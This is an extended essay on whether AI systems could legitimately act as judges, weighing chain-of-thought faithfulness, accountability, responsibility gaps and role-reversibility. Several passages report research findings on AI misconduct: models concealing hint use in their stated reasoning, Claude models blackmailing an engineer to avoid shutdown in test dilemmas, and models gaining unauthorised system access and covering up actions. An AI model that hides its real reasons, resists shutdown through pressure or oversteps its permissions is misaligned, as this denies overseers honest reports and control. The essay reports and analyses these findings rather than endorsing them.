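A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. This text can influence the answer because each new word depends partly on the words before it. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer, and they often test this by planting a hint.

Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without six kinds of hint, such as a suggested answer or information in the question's metadata. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and Young checked whether the model's written reasoning in each case acknowledged the hint. The share that did ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found lower rates in a similar test in 2025, 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39%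 for DeepSeek-R1.

Using a keyword count, Young found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their workings but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. A court's published judgment corresponds to the final answer. If an AI judge behaved the same way, the tenant would often receive a judgment that left out an influence that the working had recorded. A court could largely deal with this by giving her the working as well.

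These percentages depend partly on how the cases are classified. When Young applied three methods to the same cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A model that doesn't mention a hint may still have relied on all the reasoning it did state, much as Judge Mann relied on the emergency. Most exam questions have a single correct answer, so they are poor stand-ins for a dispute about what a landlord promised.

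Lanham and colleagues, whose experiments Young describes, tested more directly whether models' answers depend on their stated reasoning. They cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answers changed. The degree of dependence varied greatly between tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises later research in which the reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task well. At other times it was "performative", and the model kept writing long after it had settled on its answer. This is almost the reverse of Cox's account of judges, whose explanations diverge most from their operative reasons in hard cases. But a case can be hard in Cox's sense, because good theories conflict, without requiring much reasoning, and these experiments do not show how faithful a model's stated reasoning would be in such a case.

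Training can make a model's explanations more or less faithful. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test in which researchers change the factors in a question that a model called decisive in its reasoning, then check whether the answer changes as that reasoning implies. If an AI judge wrote that the landlord's text message decided the case, they could delete the message and run the case again. Developers can also use the test results to train the model to give more faithful explanations. Training that rewards only outcomes can have the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues found that when such training taught models to exploit hints, the models mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

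*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models can report on their internal states at all. The researchers inserted the internal representation of a known concept into a model's activity and measured how this changed what the model reported about its own state. Models could sometimes notice and name the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but the ability was "highly unreliable".

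Researchers usually guard against lucky guesses by inserting a concept in only half the trials and checking whether the model names the right one, as in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). In the basic set-up of *Latent Introspection* (2026), the model's most likely answer was "no" whether or not anyone had inserted a concept. Better prompts raised accuracy to as much as 84.0%. The paper also reports signs of detection in the model's intermediate layers, even when its answers showed none.

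These results are evidence that a model's statements about itself can sometimes depend on what is happening inside it, though noticing a planted word takes much less self-knowledge than knowing why one believed the tenant and not the landlord.

### What judges leave out

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) provides similar evidence about humans. It reports an experiment in which American federal judges decided a war-crimes appeal. The judges responded to the defendant's character and not to the precedent, but their written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, and did not mention the defendant's character. Law professors asked to predict the results expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. In a later study, *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021), 299 judges from seven countries decided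 an international criminal appeal, and precedent again had no effect.

The American judges would score zero by the method Young used for the models, because none of them acknowledged the influence. The comparison is rough, because the sample was small and each judge decided the case only once, so nobody knows which of them would have decided differently if the defendant had been more sympathetic. Judges also know they are not supposed to admit such an influence, so some may have noticed it and kept quiet.

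Others may have been sincerely mistaken. In choice-blindness experiments by the psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, people look at photographs of two faces and choose the more attractive one. The experimenter secretly hands them the other photograph and asks why they chose it. Most don't notice the switch, and many praise features of the face they rejected. A judge who has spent weeks on a case is in a very different position, but she too could find the arguments against a defendant convincing because she dislikes him, and not realize it.

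Katz and Zamir (2025) note in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* that human courts also decide many cases without giving detailed reasons, or any reasons at all. Juries deliberate in secret and do not explain their verdicts. Ebrahimi Afrouzi regards this as a powerful objection to the argument about AI judges, and offers only tentative replies.

John Zerilli and colleagues argue that it is a double standard to demand more of machines than of human judges. As Metikoš and van Domselaar explain their view, a judge's upbringing or mood may have shaped her decision, but the parties argue only about the reasons in her judgment. On this view, an AI's explanation need only be plausible enough to argue with. European law has not settled the point. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of automated decisions, mainly so that people can contest them, but neither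 the General Data Protection Regulation nor the AI Act specifies whether the explanation must be faithful to how the decision was made.

Metikoš and van Domselaar think the answer depends on why litigants should be able to contest a decision. If the purpose is to correct errors, an unfaithful explanation is nearly useless. Suppose a system rules against the tenant because of her postcode but writes that the text message was ambiguous. She could refute every sentence about the message without changing the result. If the purpose is to respect her as a rational person, Fuller's account still requires a connection between the stated reasons and the decision, because he takes participation in a case to mean influencing the decision by argument. A plausible but unfaithful explanation would give her something to argue about but no way to influence the decision. On either view, the stated reasons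 must be real at least to the extent that refuting them could change the decision. Judge Mann's reasons probably meet this standard, unlike the postcode system's.

### Kind or degree

Of Tasioulas's four conditions, causation is the only one that might still separate current language models from human judges. On present evidence, the difference is one of degree, since both models and judges sometimes state the reasons that drove their decisions and sometimes leave them out. Nobody knows which of them gives the real reasons more often, because researchers have not put both through the same test. Posner and Saran have already compared how judges and GPT-4o decided a war-crimes appeal. Researchers could use the same appeal to compare the written reasons of each with the factors that changed their decisions.

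People demand a judge's real reasons partly because they want the judge to be accurate in new cases. The husky classifier did well when the wolves stood in snow, but it would probably have failed with a wolf on grass. A judge that stayed accurate however the facts varied would have to respond to the facts that matter, which would remove much of the complaint. Someone could still object that nobody weighed the reasons, but that would not apply to the visitor from another planet if it weighed them and reported them truthfully. The objection is therefore about the capacity to weigh reasons and report them truthfully, and it does not support the view that a judge must be human.

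Human and AI judges differ more sharply in how far anyone can check their reasons, because only a machine can decide the same case afresh with one fact changed. An AI court could rerun the tenant's case a thousand times without the text message, or with a different postcode, and report how often the result changed. But reruns can test only the factors that someone thinks to vary. Lawyers know from long experience roughly where to look for what sways human judges, such as sympathy, prejudice and politics. An AI judge might be responding to an irrelevant detail, like the snow, that nobody would think to change.

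## Whether an AI can be accountable for a judgment

An AI court might rerun the tenant's case and show her that the text message did decide it, but she could still ask who answers for the decision. Opperman gave judges' accountability as a reason to keep judging human, and Meliniotis holds that a judgment needs an author who can take responsibility for it. These reasons rule out an AI judge only if an AI cannot be accountable, which depends on what accountability involves.

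Accountability has at least four parts. An accountable judge gives an account of her decision and revises it when someone shows her an error. The decision also expresses her own commitments, so people can properly ask her to stand behind it. Finally, she bears some blame or penalty if she has done wrong. Some of these parts can be present without the others. A bystander can give a full account of a car crash she had nothing to do with, and a parent may pay for a window that a child broke.

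### Explaining and correcting a decision

Human judges usually explain a decision only once. A tenant cannot call the judge back to ask why she believed the landlord, and on appeal the lawyers argue about the written reasons without the judge present. An AI judge could keep answering questions for as long as the tenant had any, in the tenant's own language.

But a language model does not remember deciding her case. If she asks about it a month later, the model has to produce an explanation from the file and whatever written reasoning the court kept. The court would have to keep the same version of the model and all its written reasoning, and even then the reasoning might leave out what mattered. That problem may be growing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems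 without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey therefore wants researchers to inspect models' internal activity as well as their written reasoning.

Judges have little time to change a decision after making it. In December 2011 an English family judge found that a father had injured his child. Two months later, before the court had sealed the order, she concluded that she could not tell which parent was responsible. The UK Supreme Court held in 2013 that she was entitled to change her decision. Once a court has sealed its order, normally only an appeal can correct it, and the original judge may not agree with the appeal court's ruling or learn from it.

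Language models change their minds easily, and often too easily. Researchers call the tendency to agree with whoever is talking "sycophancy", and a judge with that fault might decide for whichever party complained last. An AI judge would need to change its decision when an objection is good, but not merely because a party repeats it. Training may help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train such faults out of a model. For the ten faults they studied, the best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat those that 28 experienced researchers devised in up to eight hours.

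When an appeal court overturns a model's decision, the model does not change unless somebody retrains it. Retraining can correct the mistake in every courtroom at once, which no appeal court can do with human judges. If the tenant mainly wants to spare other tenants the same mistake, an AI court could serve her better than a human one. But retraining does not obviously help if she wants the judge who wronged her to recognise the mistake as its own.

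### Standing behind a decision

Tasioulas thinks a machine could never own a decision in this way. He grants for the sake of argument that an AI judge decides lawfully and that its legal reasons really cause its decisions, but he still finds something missing. A human judge, he says, makes commitments at three levels:

- She commits to the law, as a set of standards that give both her and the litigants reasons to act.
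- She commits to deciding by that law, in general and in each case.
- She commits to this particular decision as the one the law requires.

A human judge decides through what Tasioulas calls rational autonomy, the capacity to step back from one's inclinations, weigh the reasons for and against an option, and act on the conclusion. She could have refused to serve a legal system she thought unjust, or decided the case differently, so the litigants and the public can ask her to answer for what she did.

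Tasioulas holds that having an answerable judge is valuable whether or not it makes decisions more accurate. He points out that litigants can value this even when they strongly disagree with the decision, and that people want their day in court even when they expect to lose. He also cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even if a human might make more errors, though she herself prefers the algorithm. This evidence is suggestive at best. People who expect to lose may want a hearing so that they can speak, or because they still have some hope of winning, and neither reason requires a judge who can commit to anything.

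Tasioulas argues that an AI cannot commit at any of these levels because it cannot step back from a question, such as whether to support the legal system, and settle it by deliberation. He extends this argument to the more general AI that the computer scientist Stuart Russell anticipates. Russell treats intelligence as skill in achieving goals, so a highly intelligent system could have the ultimate goal of making as many paper clips as possible, and it would never deliberate about whether they were worth making.

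This is a good argument about a system that only pursues a goal someone has given it, but language models are harder to classify. If you ask a current model whether a judge should apply an eviction law she thinks is cruel, it can set out the case for applying the law, for refusing and for resigning, and then choose one. A sceptic will say that the model has stated a commitment without making one, and the model cannot refute that by writing more.

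But a commitment also constrains what someone does later. A judge who is committed to the law applies it even when she dislikes the defendant or nobody will check. If a system's values disappear whenever the situation changes, that is good evidence that it hasn't committed itself to them, although consistent values wouldn't prove that it has.

### How far trained values hold

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct its models' behaviour in fictional dilemmas, where they sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer who was about to shut them down. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but this reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15% of tests. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

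The most efficient examples showed an AI giving careful advice to a person with an ethical dilemma, rather than an AI facing temptation itself. They worked as well as a set of temptation examples 28 times as large. In another experiment, using documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why) along with stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such training lasted through later rounds of reinforcement learning.

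A model can acquire a value in one setting and act on it in a very different one, especially if the training explains the value. That looks a little like commitment. The philosophers Vallor and Vierkant (2024) would disagree. In *Find the Gap*, they argue that any improvement in a machine's moral behaviour comes from its designers' understanding of moral reasons. In their view, being responsible is a skill that must be actively maintained, like mountain biking, and a system that understands neither norms nor criticism cannot maintain it. The success of training that includes reasons is some evidence against this view, because a system that merely copied behaviour should learn most from examples of the behaviour. But a text that includes reasons may simply carry more information, so the evidence isn't decisive.

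Other results count against commitment more directly. Training on the temptations themselves improved scores on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour in broader audits. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, and a judge who kept her oath only when called by a certain name would not be very committed to the law. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap remained even in the later Claude Opus 4.5.

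Lindsey, writing almost seven months later, is more pessimistic. Lindsey says that training intended to give models good values often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions their instructions did not allow. Cover-ups are particularly serious in a judge, because nobody can hold a judge to account without finding out what happened.

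Human judges' commitments vary with circumstances too, as the influence of the defendant's character in the war-crimes appeal suggests. Vallor and Vierkant cite experiments in which hunger, tiredness or the sight of a national flag seemed to affect people's choices, though they acknowledge that researchers dispute such findings. Tasioulas expects the complaint that he compares machines with idealised judges. He replies that human judging can at least live up to its ideals, so we can reasonably hope that it will.

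If training can reduce a failure rate from 22% to 3%, it seems reasonable to hope for better behaviour from machines as well. But current models can fail for reasons, such as a change of name, that nobody familiar with human judges would think to guard against, so a court could not yet rely on their values in an unfamiliar case.

More reliable values would still not fully meet Tasioulas's standard. The judge he describes is free to conclude that the law does not deserve her support, and some judges have resigned over laws they thought unjust. A government would want an AI judge to apply its statutes reliably, so developers would probably train it never to act on such a conclusion. Human judges don't choose their upbringing or legal education either, but they can examine the values they acquired from them, and they can resign. An AI judge would need a similar freedom to refuse in order to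 fully meet the standard, and probably no state would buy an AI judge with that freedom.

### Whether the designers can answer instead

One reply is that the people who design the system and decide to use it in court are still answerable. Tasioulas calls this "a vitally important point", but he thinks answering for a system differs from making one decision and standing behind it. The designers answer in a diffuse way to everyone the system affects, while a judge answers directly to the person whose case she decided. A minister could tell the tenant that the system is right in 95% of rent cases, but not that he had listened to her evidence and disbelieved it.

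Developers sometimes answer for their systems as a minister might. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company blamed its operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It described changes it had made and planned an independent review. This is a fairly serious way of taking responsibility for a system. But if a court sent the tenant a similar statement, she would learn what kind of mistake the system tended to make, but not why it had rejected her account.

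A court could appoint an official to answer for each AI decision. Vallor and Vierkant's example of airline desk agents shows how this can fail. A stranded passenger is angry, but the agent did not cause the problem, knows only what is on the screen and has almost no power to help. Both know it would be unfair to blame the agent. An official who could only read out the AI's decision to the tenant would be in the same position. If he could reconsider her case and change the result, he could properly answer for it, but then he would be the judge.

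### Responsibility gaps

Philosophers have argued about who is responsible for what machines do since at least 2004, when Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". He was concerned with machines that work unsupervised and adapt in ways their makers cannot fully predict. It seems unfair to blame the makers or operators for harm they could not have foreseen or prevented. We can't blame the machine either, because it is not a moral agent, yet it seems unjust for nobody to be responsible.

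Critics reply that whoever chose to use an unpredictable machine is responsible for the results. This is convincing if the choice was reckless, but much less so under the equal-accuracy test, because replacing judges with something at least as accurate would be a defensible choice. A tenant evicted because of the machine's error might then find that nobody was at fault.

The same can happen in a court of humans. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) describes how a group's votes can combine into a decision that none of its members wanted. Suppose that three judges may evict the tenant only if her rent was overdue, the landlord gave valid notice and he had not agreed to a deduction. Each judge thinks that just one condition fails, but each picks a different one.

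| | Rent overdue? | Notice valid? | No agreement? | Evict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second judge | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority on each condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the court votes on each condition separately, it evicts her, although every judge would have let her stay. Each judge can show that they voted consistently and deny responsibility for the result. A court can avoid this by voting on the outcome instead, but the example shows that a responsibility gap can arise without a machine.

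Vallor and Vierkant agree that the gap is not unique to machines, and they think Matthias misidentified its source. People often lack full knowledge and control of their own behaviour, but we still hold them responsible. Suppose a doctor misses a diagnosis, leaving her patient permanently disabled, and honestly cannot say why. She is still the person who must answer to the patient, even if she was not to blame. If an automated system makes the same error, and a team of doctors and engineers only checks samples of its results, the patient will not know whom to confront. Perhaps no one on the team will feel that they owe the patient an answer.

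But if a single doctor had invented, built and used the system, she would clearly be answerable, even if she understood its error no better than the team did. Vallor and Vierkant conclude that the difficulty comes from dividing a decision among many people, none of whom is exposed to the patient's response. They call this a vulnerability gap. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) similarly concludes that the AI responsibility gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether groups can be responsible.

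On this account, a statute could help by making one authority answerable for everything an AI court decides. The tenant would then know whom to confront, unlike the diagnostic team's patient. But an authority responsible for a hundred thousand cases would hardly be exposed to the tenant's response as the doctor is to the patient's.

Vallor and Vierkant care about this exposure partly because blame helps people become more responsible. A patient's pained reaction may make the doctor more careful next time. If that were the only benefit, retraining could replace blame, at least when the retrained system behaved just as well. They add that people who can hurt one another also build trust and solidarity when they speak honestly about a wrong. Only this second benefit would survive the equal-accuracy test. It is much easier to imagine between a doctor and her patient than between a judge and a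 tenant, because the law deliberately protects judges from the people they judge.

### Blame, penalties and companies

In 1971 an Indiana judge approved a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter. He held no hearing and appointed nobody to represent the girl, who believed the surgeon was removing her appendix. She learned the truth years later and sued. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that the judge was immune because approving the request was a judicial act. Courts defend this immunity by arguing that judges who feared lawsuits would decide less independently.

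Removal is also rare. The UK Parliament has used its power to remove a senior judge only once, in 1830, against Sir Jonah Barrington, an Irish judge who had taken litigants' money. A judge who makes an honest mistake, even a disastrous one, normally suffers only embarrassment when a higher court points it out.

The absence of penalties is a weak reason to reject AI judges. The philosopher John Danaher has described a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm that a robot caused, but nobody deserves punishment. Nobody deserves it for a human judge's honest mistake either. The gap matters more for deliberate wrongdoing. If someone bribed an engineer to alter the AI judge, there would be a human culprit, but if the AI itself hid evidence to reach a result, there might not be. Blame also helps the person wronged, and *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* gives it an important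 role in how victims of AI make sense of what happened to them.

Some accountability is possible without any feeling. A company cannot feel shame, but courts can fine it, order it to pay compensation or dissolve it. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* summarises the philosopher Christian List's argument that AI systems might bear responsibility as organisations do. A state could set up a fund to compensate tenants whom its AI court wrongly evicted. They would then receive more than they could usually get by suing a human judge.

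The comparison is limited because penalties change a company's behaviour through people. Shareholders lose money, directors fear for their jobs, and somebody rewrites the company's procedures. Fining an AI model with no people behind it would change nothing. If taxpayers filled the compensation fund, the people who chose the model might not care how often it paid out. To give someone a reason to correct the system, the fund would have to draw on the budget or profits of whoever could do so. Vallor and Vierkant report that victims of grave harm tend not to be satisfied when a company is fined but nobody in particular is blamed. Financial liability therefore compensates the tenant and may improve the system, but it doesn't give the tenant anyone who answers for the decision.

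Companies do seem able to make commitments, though. A company can adopt a policy, keep to it when it becomes expensive, and have to answer for breaking it, even after everyone who wrote the policy has left. If that is a commitment, then committing doesn't require a single mind with feelings. A defender of Tasioulas would say that the company's commitments depend on employees who understand and uphold them. An AI court's commitments could likewise depend on its human staff, but the objection was that the AI could not commit by itself.

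### Whether a verdict should weigh on the judge

Sonali Chakravarti, a political theorist who studies juries, thinks judging should be hard to bear. In *AI is showing up in court cases*, she discusses the 2026 film *Mercy*, in which an AI judge will execute a police officer unless he lowers his "guilt score" from 97.5% to 92%. A program can measure how much uncertainty there is, she argues, but jurors must also consider what kind it is. Their unease may mean they need to talk longer or that the evidence is too weak. They know they may be hurting an innocent person, and by giving a verdict they show they are willing to take responsibility for the punishment.

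If this unease mainly makes jurors more careful, its benefit is better verdicts, and the equal-accuracy test removes that advantage. Chakravarti means more than that, but the history she recounts is awkward for her argument. The legal historian James Whitman traced the standard of reasonable doubt to medieval Christians who feared that judgment belonged to God. Whitman thinks that requiring unanimity gave jurors "moral comfort", because twelve people could share the responsibility. These rules seem to have lightened the burden so that people could bring themselves to convict, but if a verdict ought to weigh as heavily as possible, a single juror should decide.

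Still, a burden can be worth bearing even if people need help with it. Danaher argues that we should sometimes face a tragic choice and accept responsibility for it instead of passing it to someone else. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* quotes him as saying that "we live with the consequences". A judge who sends a man to prison for twenty years knows that she did it and may still think about him years later, whereas an AI judge would go on to the next case.

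Whether this difference matters depends on what it means for a verdict to weigh on someone. A judge might reread the evidence, ask for more when she is unsure, convict only when she has no doubts left, and then sleep soundly. Most people would say she took the case seriously. A machine could take similar care without being able to suffer. It could spend more computation on graver charges, require stronger evidence, and reopen a case when new facts appeared.

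But suppose the man was innocent, and after his release he learns that the careful judge felt nothing when she heard about the mistake. He might reasonably resent this, even though her guilt would not give him back the years he lost. His complaint would apply to any machine that cannot feel guilt, however carefully it had tried his case. But it does not show that a judge must be human, because it concerns the capacity for guilt and would not apply to a machine that had this capacity.

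The complaint is also a strange basis for designing a court. Many judges never learn of their mistakes, and nobody thinks their verdicts are less legitimate for that reason. If developers could build a machine that suffered over its verdicts, a court would have to decide whether to make it suffer in tens of thousands of cases a year.

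## Whether the judge must be someone who could be judged

Even if a machine suffered over its verdicts, no court could evict it or send it to prison. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that this disqualifies it from judging people, however well it decides. They want judging to be role-reversible, meaning that whoever judges could also come before the same process. The idea goes back at least to Aristotle, who described democracy as ruling and obeying in turn.

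### Judgment as self-rule

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson reason roughly as follows:

1. In a democracy, citizens share responsibility for what their courts decide. They do not stand outside the process, like people waiting to hear from an oracle.
2. A judge should therefore be able to say that her decision applies limits "we have decided to impose on ourselves", and that somebody else just happens to be on the receiving end this time.
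3. The person before her should be able to say that citizens run this process themselves, and that somebody else just happens to be running it this time.
4. Neither can say so truthfully unless the two could have changed places.
5. A machine cannot undergo a trial or a punishment as a person does, so it could not have changed places with anyone.

It follows that a machine should not judge people, and more accurate verdicts would make no difference. In a review for Jotwell, the American law professor Frank Pasquale quotes the pair's claim that role-reversibility has "intrinsic value" even if it does nothing for accuracy. Writing again four years later, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, call it a "deontic reason" to keep some judgment human, meaning a reason that holds whatever the results. (They also say that it makes mercy possible,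 which is a separate claim.)

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's model is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft goes back to ordinary life the next day, and the neighbour could have been the juror instead. In the draft that Pasquale quotes, they value jurors for responding "as humans, not as officials", and their argument does not rely on jurors having a better sense of right and wrong than officials. The jurors' response keeps the human toll of judgment in view even when a judge sitting alone would have reached the same verdict. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson concede that courts did not, in any strong sense, adopt juries for this reason.

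The popularity of juries is only weak evidence for the argument that a judge must be someone who could be judged. People may value juries because twelve strangers bring different experience to a case, or because a government finds them harder to control than a judge. Neither advantage depends on jurors being able to change places with the defendant.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson also say that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors and judges when it has robot defendants. They offer this partly as a joke for science-fiction enthusiasts, but it shows that they do not object to machines as such. A law that let people sue an AI would not be enough to make it a real defendant, because an AI with nothing to lose would not be vulnerable to the court in the way the tenant is. Pasquale imagines a robot programmed to look remorseful on its way to jail, and thinks it would only be simulating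 a loss. He also cites other scholars' warning that companies could use robots with legal personality as "liability shields", which gives a state good reason not to create robot defendants merely to make its robot judges eligible.

### Human judges who could not change places

Many human judges could not change places with the people before them either, at least not in every sense.

| Judge and party | Could the judge face the same process? | Could the party have been the judge? |
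|---|---|---|
| A juror and a neighbour accused of theft | Yes | Yes |
| An adult and a child of twelve | Not now, but she could have as a child | Not for many years |
| A citizen and a foreign visitor | Yes | Usually not |
| A judge who owns her home and a tenant | Only if she becomes a tenant | Only after a legal career |
| A king whom no court may try, and a subject | No | No |
| An AI and a tenant | No | Only if humans also judge |

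The child's case is easier to reconcile with the argument. A youth court could have tried the judge when she was twelve, and the child may grow up to be a judge, so although the two cannot change places today, they can over a lifetime.

A tourist on trial for stealing a phone is a harder case. A court could try the judge for the same offence, but the tourist could probably never have been a judge or juror there. He also had no part in making the law, so he cannot say that "we" imposed it on ourselves. If people were entitled to a human judge because the two could change places, he would have a weaker claim to one than a local defendant. That seems wrong, since a foreigner in an unfamiliar court is, if anything, more vulnerable.

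Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, make a more general criticism. Actual reversals are rare, because judges tend to keep their posts for years and often decide about people much less fortunate than themselves. If it is enough that judge and judged *might* have changed places, the condition is too easy to satisfy. Sparks and Jayaram imagine a society that chooses its rulers at random in childhood and gives them wide discretion for life. Any subject might have been a ruler, but we would hardly call the rulers' decisions democratic. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that role-reversibility comes in degrees and that this society has little of it. But apart from juries, most courts have little of it too, so the objection to AI judges also applies to many human judges.

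A weaker condition fits these cases better. It requires only that the judge live under the law she applies, whether or not the other party could ever do her job. The judges of the child and the tourist meet it, and so does the judge who owns her home, because the law of contracts and debts binds her too. The king does not meet it, which helps explain why people object to him.

An AI judge doesn't meet this condition either. But whereas the king is above the law and may do things to his subjects that they may not do to him, the AI gains no privilege from its immunity, because it has no private life in which to break a promise or fall behind on the rent. The tenant can resent a king who evicts her when he could never lose his own home, but it is less clear that she has the same complaint against an AI, which never had one.

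### What changing places is for

When two children share a cake, parents often let one cut and the other choose, so that the child who cuts has a reason to cut evenly. If they had a machine that always cut exact halves, the parents would not need this rule, if even halves were all they wanted from it.

In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies to Brennan-Marquez and Henderson that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. Role-reversibility could therefore be necessary for human judges but not for AI judges. Ebrahimi Afrouzi concedes this even though he rejects AI judges on another ground, that they would decide by correlation. Whether the reply succeeds depends on what the ends are, and defenders of role-reversibility have suggested at least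 three: restraint, a sense of gravity and self-rule.

The traditional reason for requiring a judge to be someone who could be judged is restraint. As Sparks and Jayaram explain, people who are bound by their own decisions have a reason not to be harsh, because next time they could be on the other side. A machine has no such reason, but a state could apply the same check to the people who control the machine. Ministers who approve the model, and managers of the company that trains it, would have to let it decide their own disputes and any charges against them, with no private alternative. This would restrain the people who choose how harsh the system is. A minister who owns three houses would still have little to fear from a rent court, but the same is true of a minister who appoints human judges.

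Brennan-Marquez and Henderson also want the judge to respect the gravity of the decision from the perspective of the person judged. If that matters because it makes judges more careful, the equal-accuracy test removes it. If the tenant is owed a judge who grasps what losing a home is like, the aim is a form of empathy, and the mere possibility of changing places is a poor way to secure it. A judge who has never been inside a prison learns little about prison from the fact that she could be sent there. A former prisoner would know far more, but few countries would want to appoint one as a judge.

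Self-rule is harder for a machine to provide. If an AI judged her case, the tenant could still say that she and her fellow citizens had chosen the process, but not that one of them was carrying it out. Sparks and Jayaram borrow a distinction from the philosopher Niko Kolodny between procedures that give everyone an equal say and "merely equal" ones that give nobody a say, such as a lottery for military service. A conscript can accept the result as fair, and as his country's decision, even though no citizen picked him. An AI court might be equal in the same way, but unlike the conscript, the tenant has presented arguments for a decision in her favor. On Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's view, her fellow citizens should be the ones to weigh her reasons for staying.

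The citizens who would have done the weighing also lose something. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracies start to fail when people lose a sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. People who have to apply a law to somebody in front of them keep asking whether it is a good law. Tasioulas adds that if humans stop deciding cases, they may lose the skill they need to criticise a machine's decisions.

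This gives a reason to keep human judging, but mostly where ordinary citizens do some of it. In many countries, professional judges decide rent cases. If a machine replaced them, a few hundred lawyers would lose the practice of judging, but the tenant would lose nothing she had before. A state that cared about self-rule might do better to keep or introduce juries for serious crimes than to insist on professional judges for every unpaid bill. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply therefore answers the concern about restraint well but the concern about self-rule only partly, and the unanswered part supports juries and lay magistrates more than human judges in general.

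### Answering to the same law

Tasioulas's argument from relation does not require judge and litigant to change places. It rests on what he calls reciprocity, in which they recognise each other as rational agents and act as such. The tenant who relied on the rule about promises and the judge who decides in her favour because of it use the same capacity to apply the same standard, and both are answerable to that standard.

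Tasioulas thinks this relation exists on two levels. Any two human beings can have it, because both can try to act on good reasons, including those a law creates. Members of the same political community can also have it in relation to their own law. Juries extend it to citizens with no legal training, and democracy extends it from applying laws to making them. He thinks reciprocity is largely valuable in itself, even when the court gets the law wrong, although persistent errors or a grossly unjust law could reduce or perhaps destroy its value.

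This handles the tourist's case better than role-reversibility does. He and his judge can both follow the law against theft, so they have the general relation, though not the political one. It also suggests that shared membership is helpful but not required.

*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) gives membership a more central place, arguing that people trust judges partly because judges commit to taking part in the community their judgments help create. An AI judge would not have to live with the effects of its rulings, such as a change in its city's rents, but some human judges don't either. Several Caribbean countries still send their final appeals to a court of mostly British judges in London, and judges from all over the world tried war crimes committed in the former Yugoslavia. People complain about being ruled by outsiders in such cases, so membership evidently matters to them, but few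 would say that the judges might as well have been machines.

Tasioulas links the trial to the work of the legal philosopher Antony Duff. In *The Trial on Trial* (2007), Duff and his colleagues hold that a criminal trial is valuable as a process of calling an offender to account, as well as a means of finding out who is guilty. A court that convicted the right man while he was in a coma would reach the truth, but it would not call him to account, since he could neither admit the charge nor contest it.

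This view bears on who should judge because people give an account *to* someone. The accused owes his account to the public, not to the judge personally, and in most systems a prosecutor accuses him on the public's behalf. If an AI decided the case, human beings could still call him to account, but they would not be the ones to respond to his answer. An employee whose colleagues ask him to explain some missing money would feel cheated if they passed his explanation to a program and read out the result, even if the result was right. This seems a good reason for citizens to give the verdict in criminal trials, which a jury can do whoever presides. It does not apply to the tenant, because nobody has accused her of a crime and the court's job is to settle a disagreement about money between her and her landlord.

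### Power without a will

Sparks and Jayaram draw almost the opposite lesson from the relation between judge and judged. They start from the theory of freedom as non-domination, which the philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to develop. A kind master may never interfere with his slave, but she is still unfree because he could interfere whenever he chose. On this theory, one party dominates another if it is an agent, it can interfere intentionally in the other's choices, and nothing adequately controls its power to do so. Pettit suggests an "eyeball test" for freedom, which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

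Laws reduce domination by limiting what officials may do. But somebody has to decide what a law means in a particular case, and Sparks and Jayaram argue that this lets domination return. If the tenant's case depends on whether she acted "reasonably", she will dress carefully, speak respectfully, and hope the judge is well rested.

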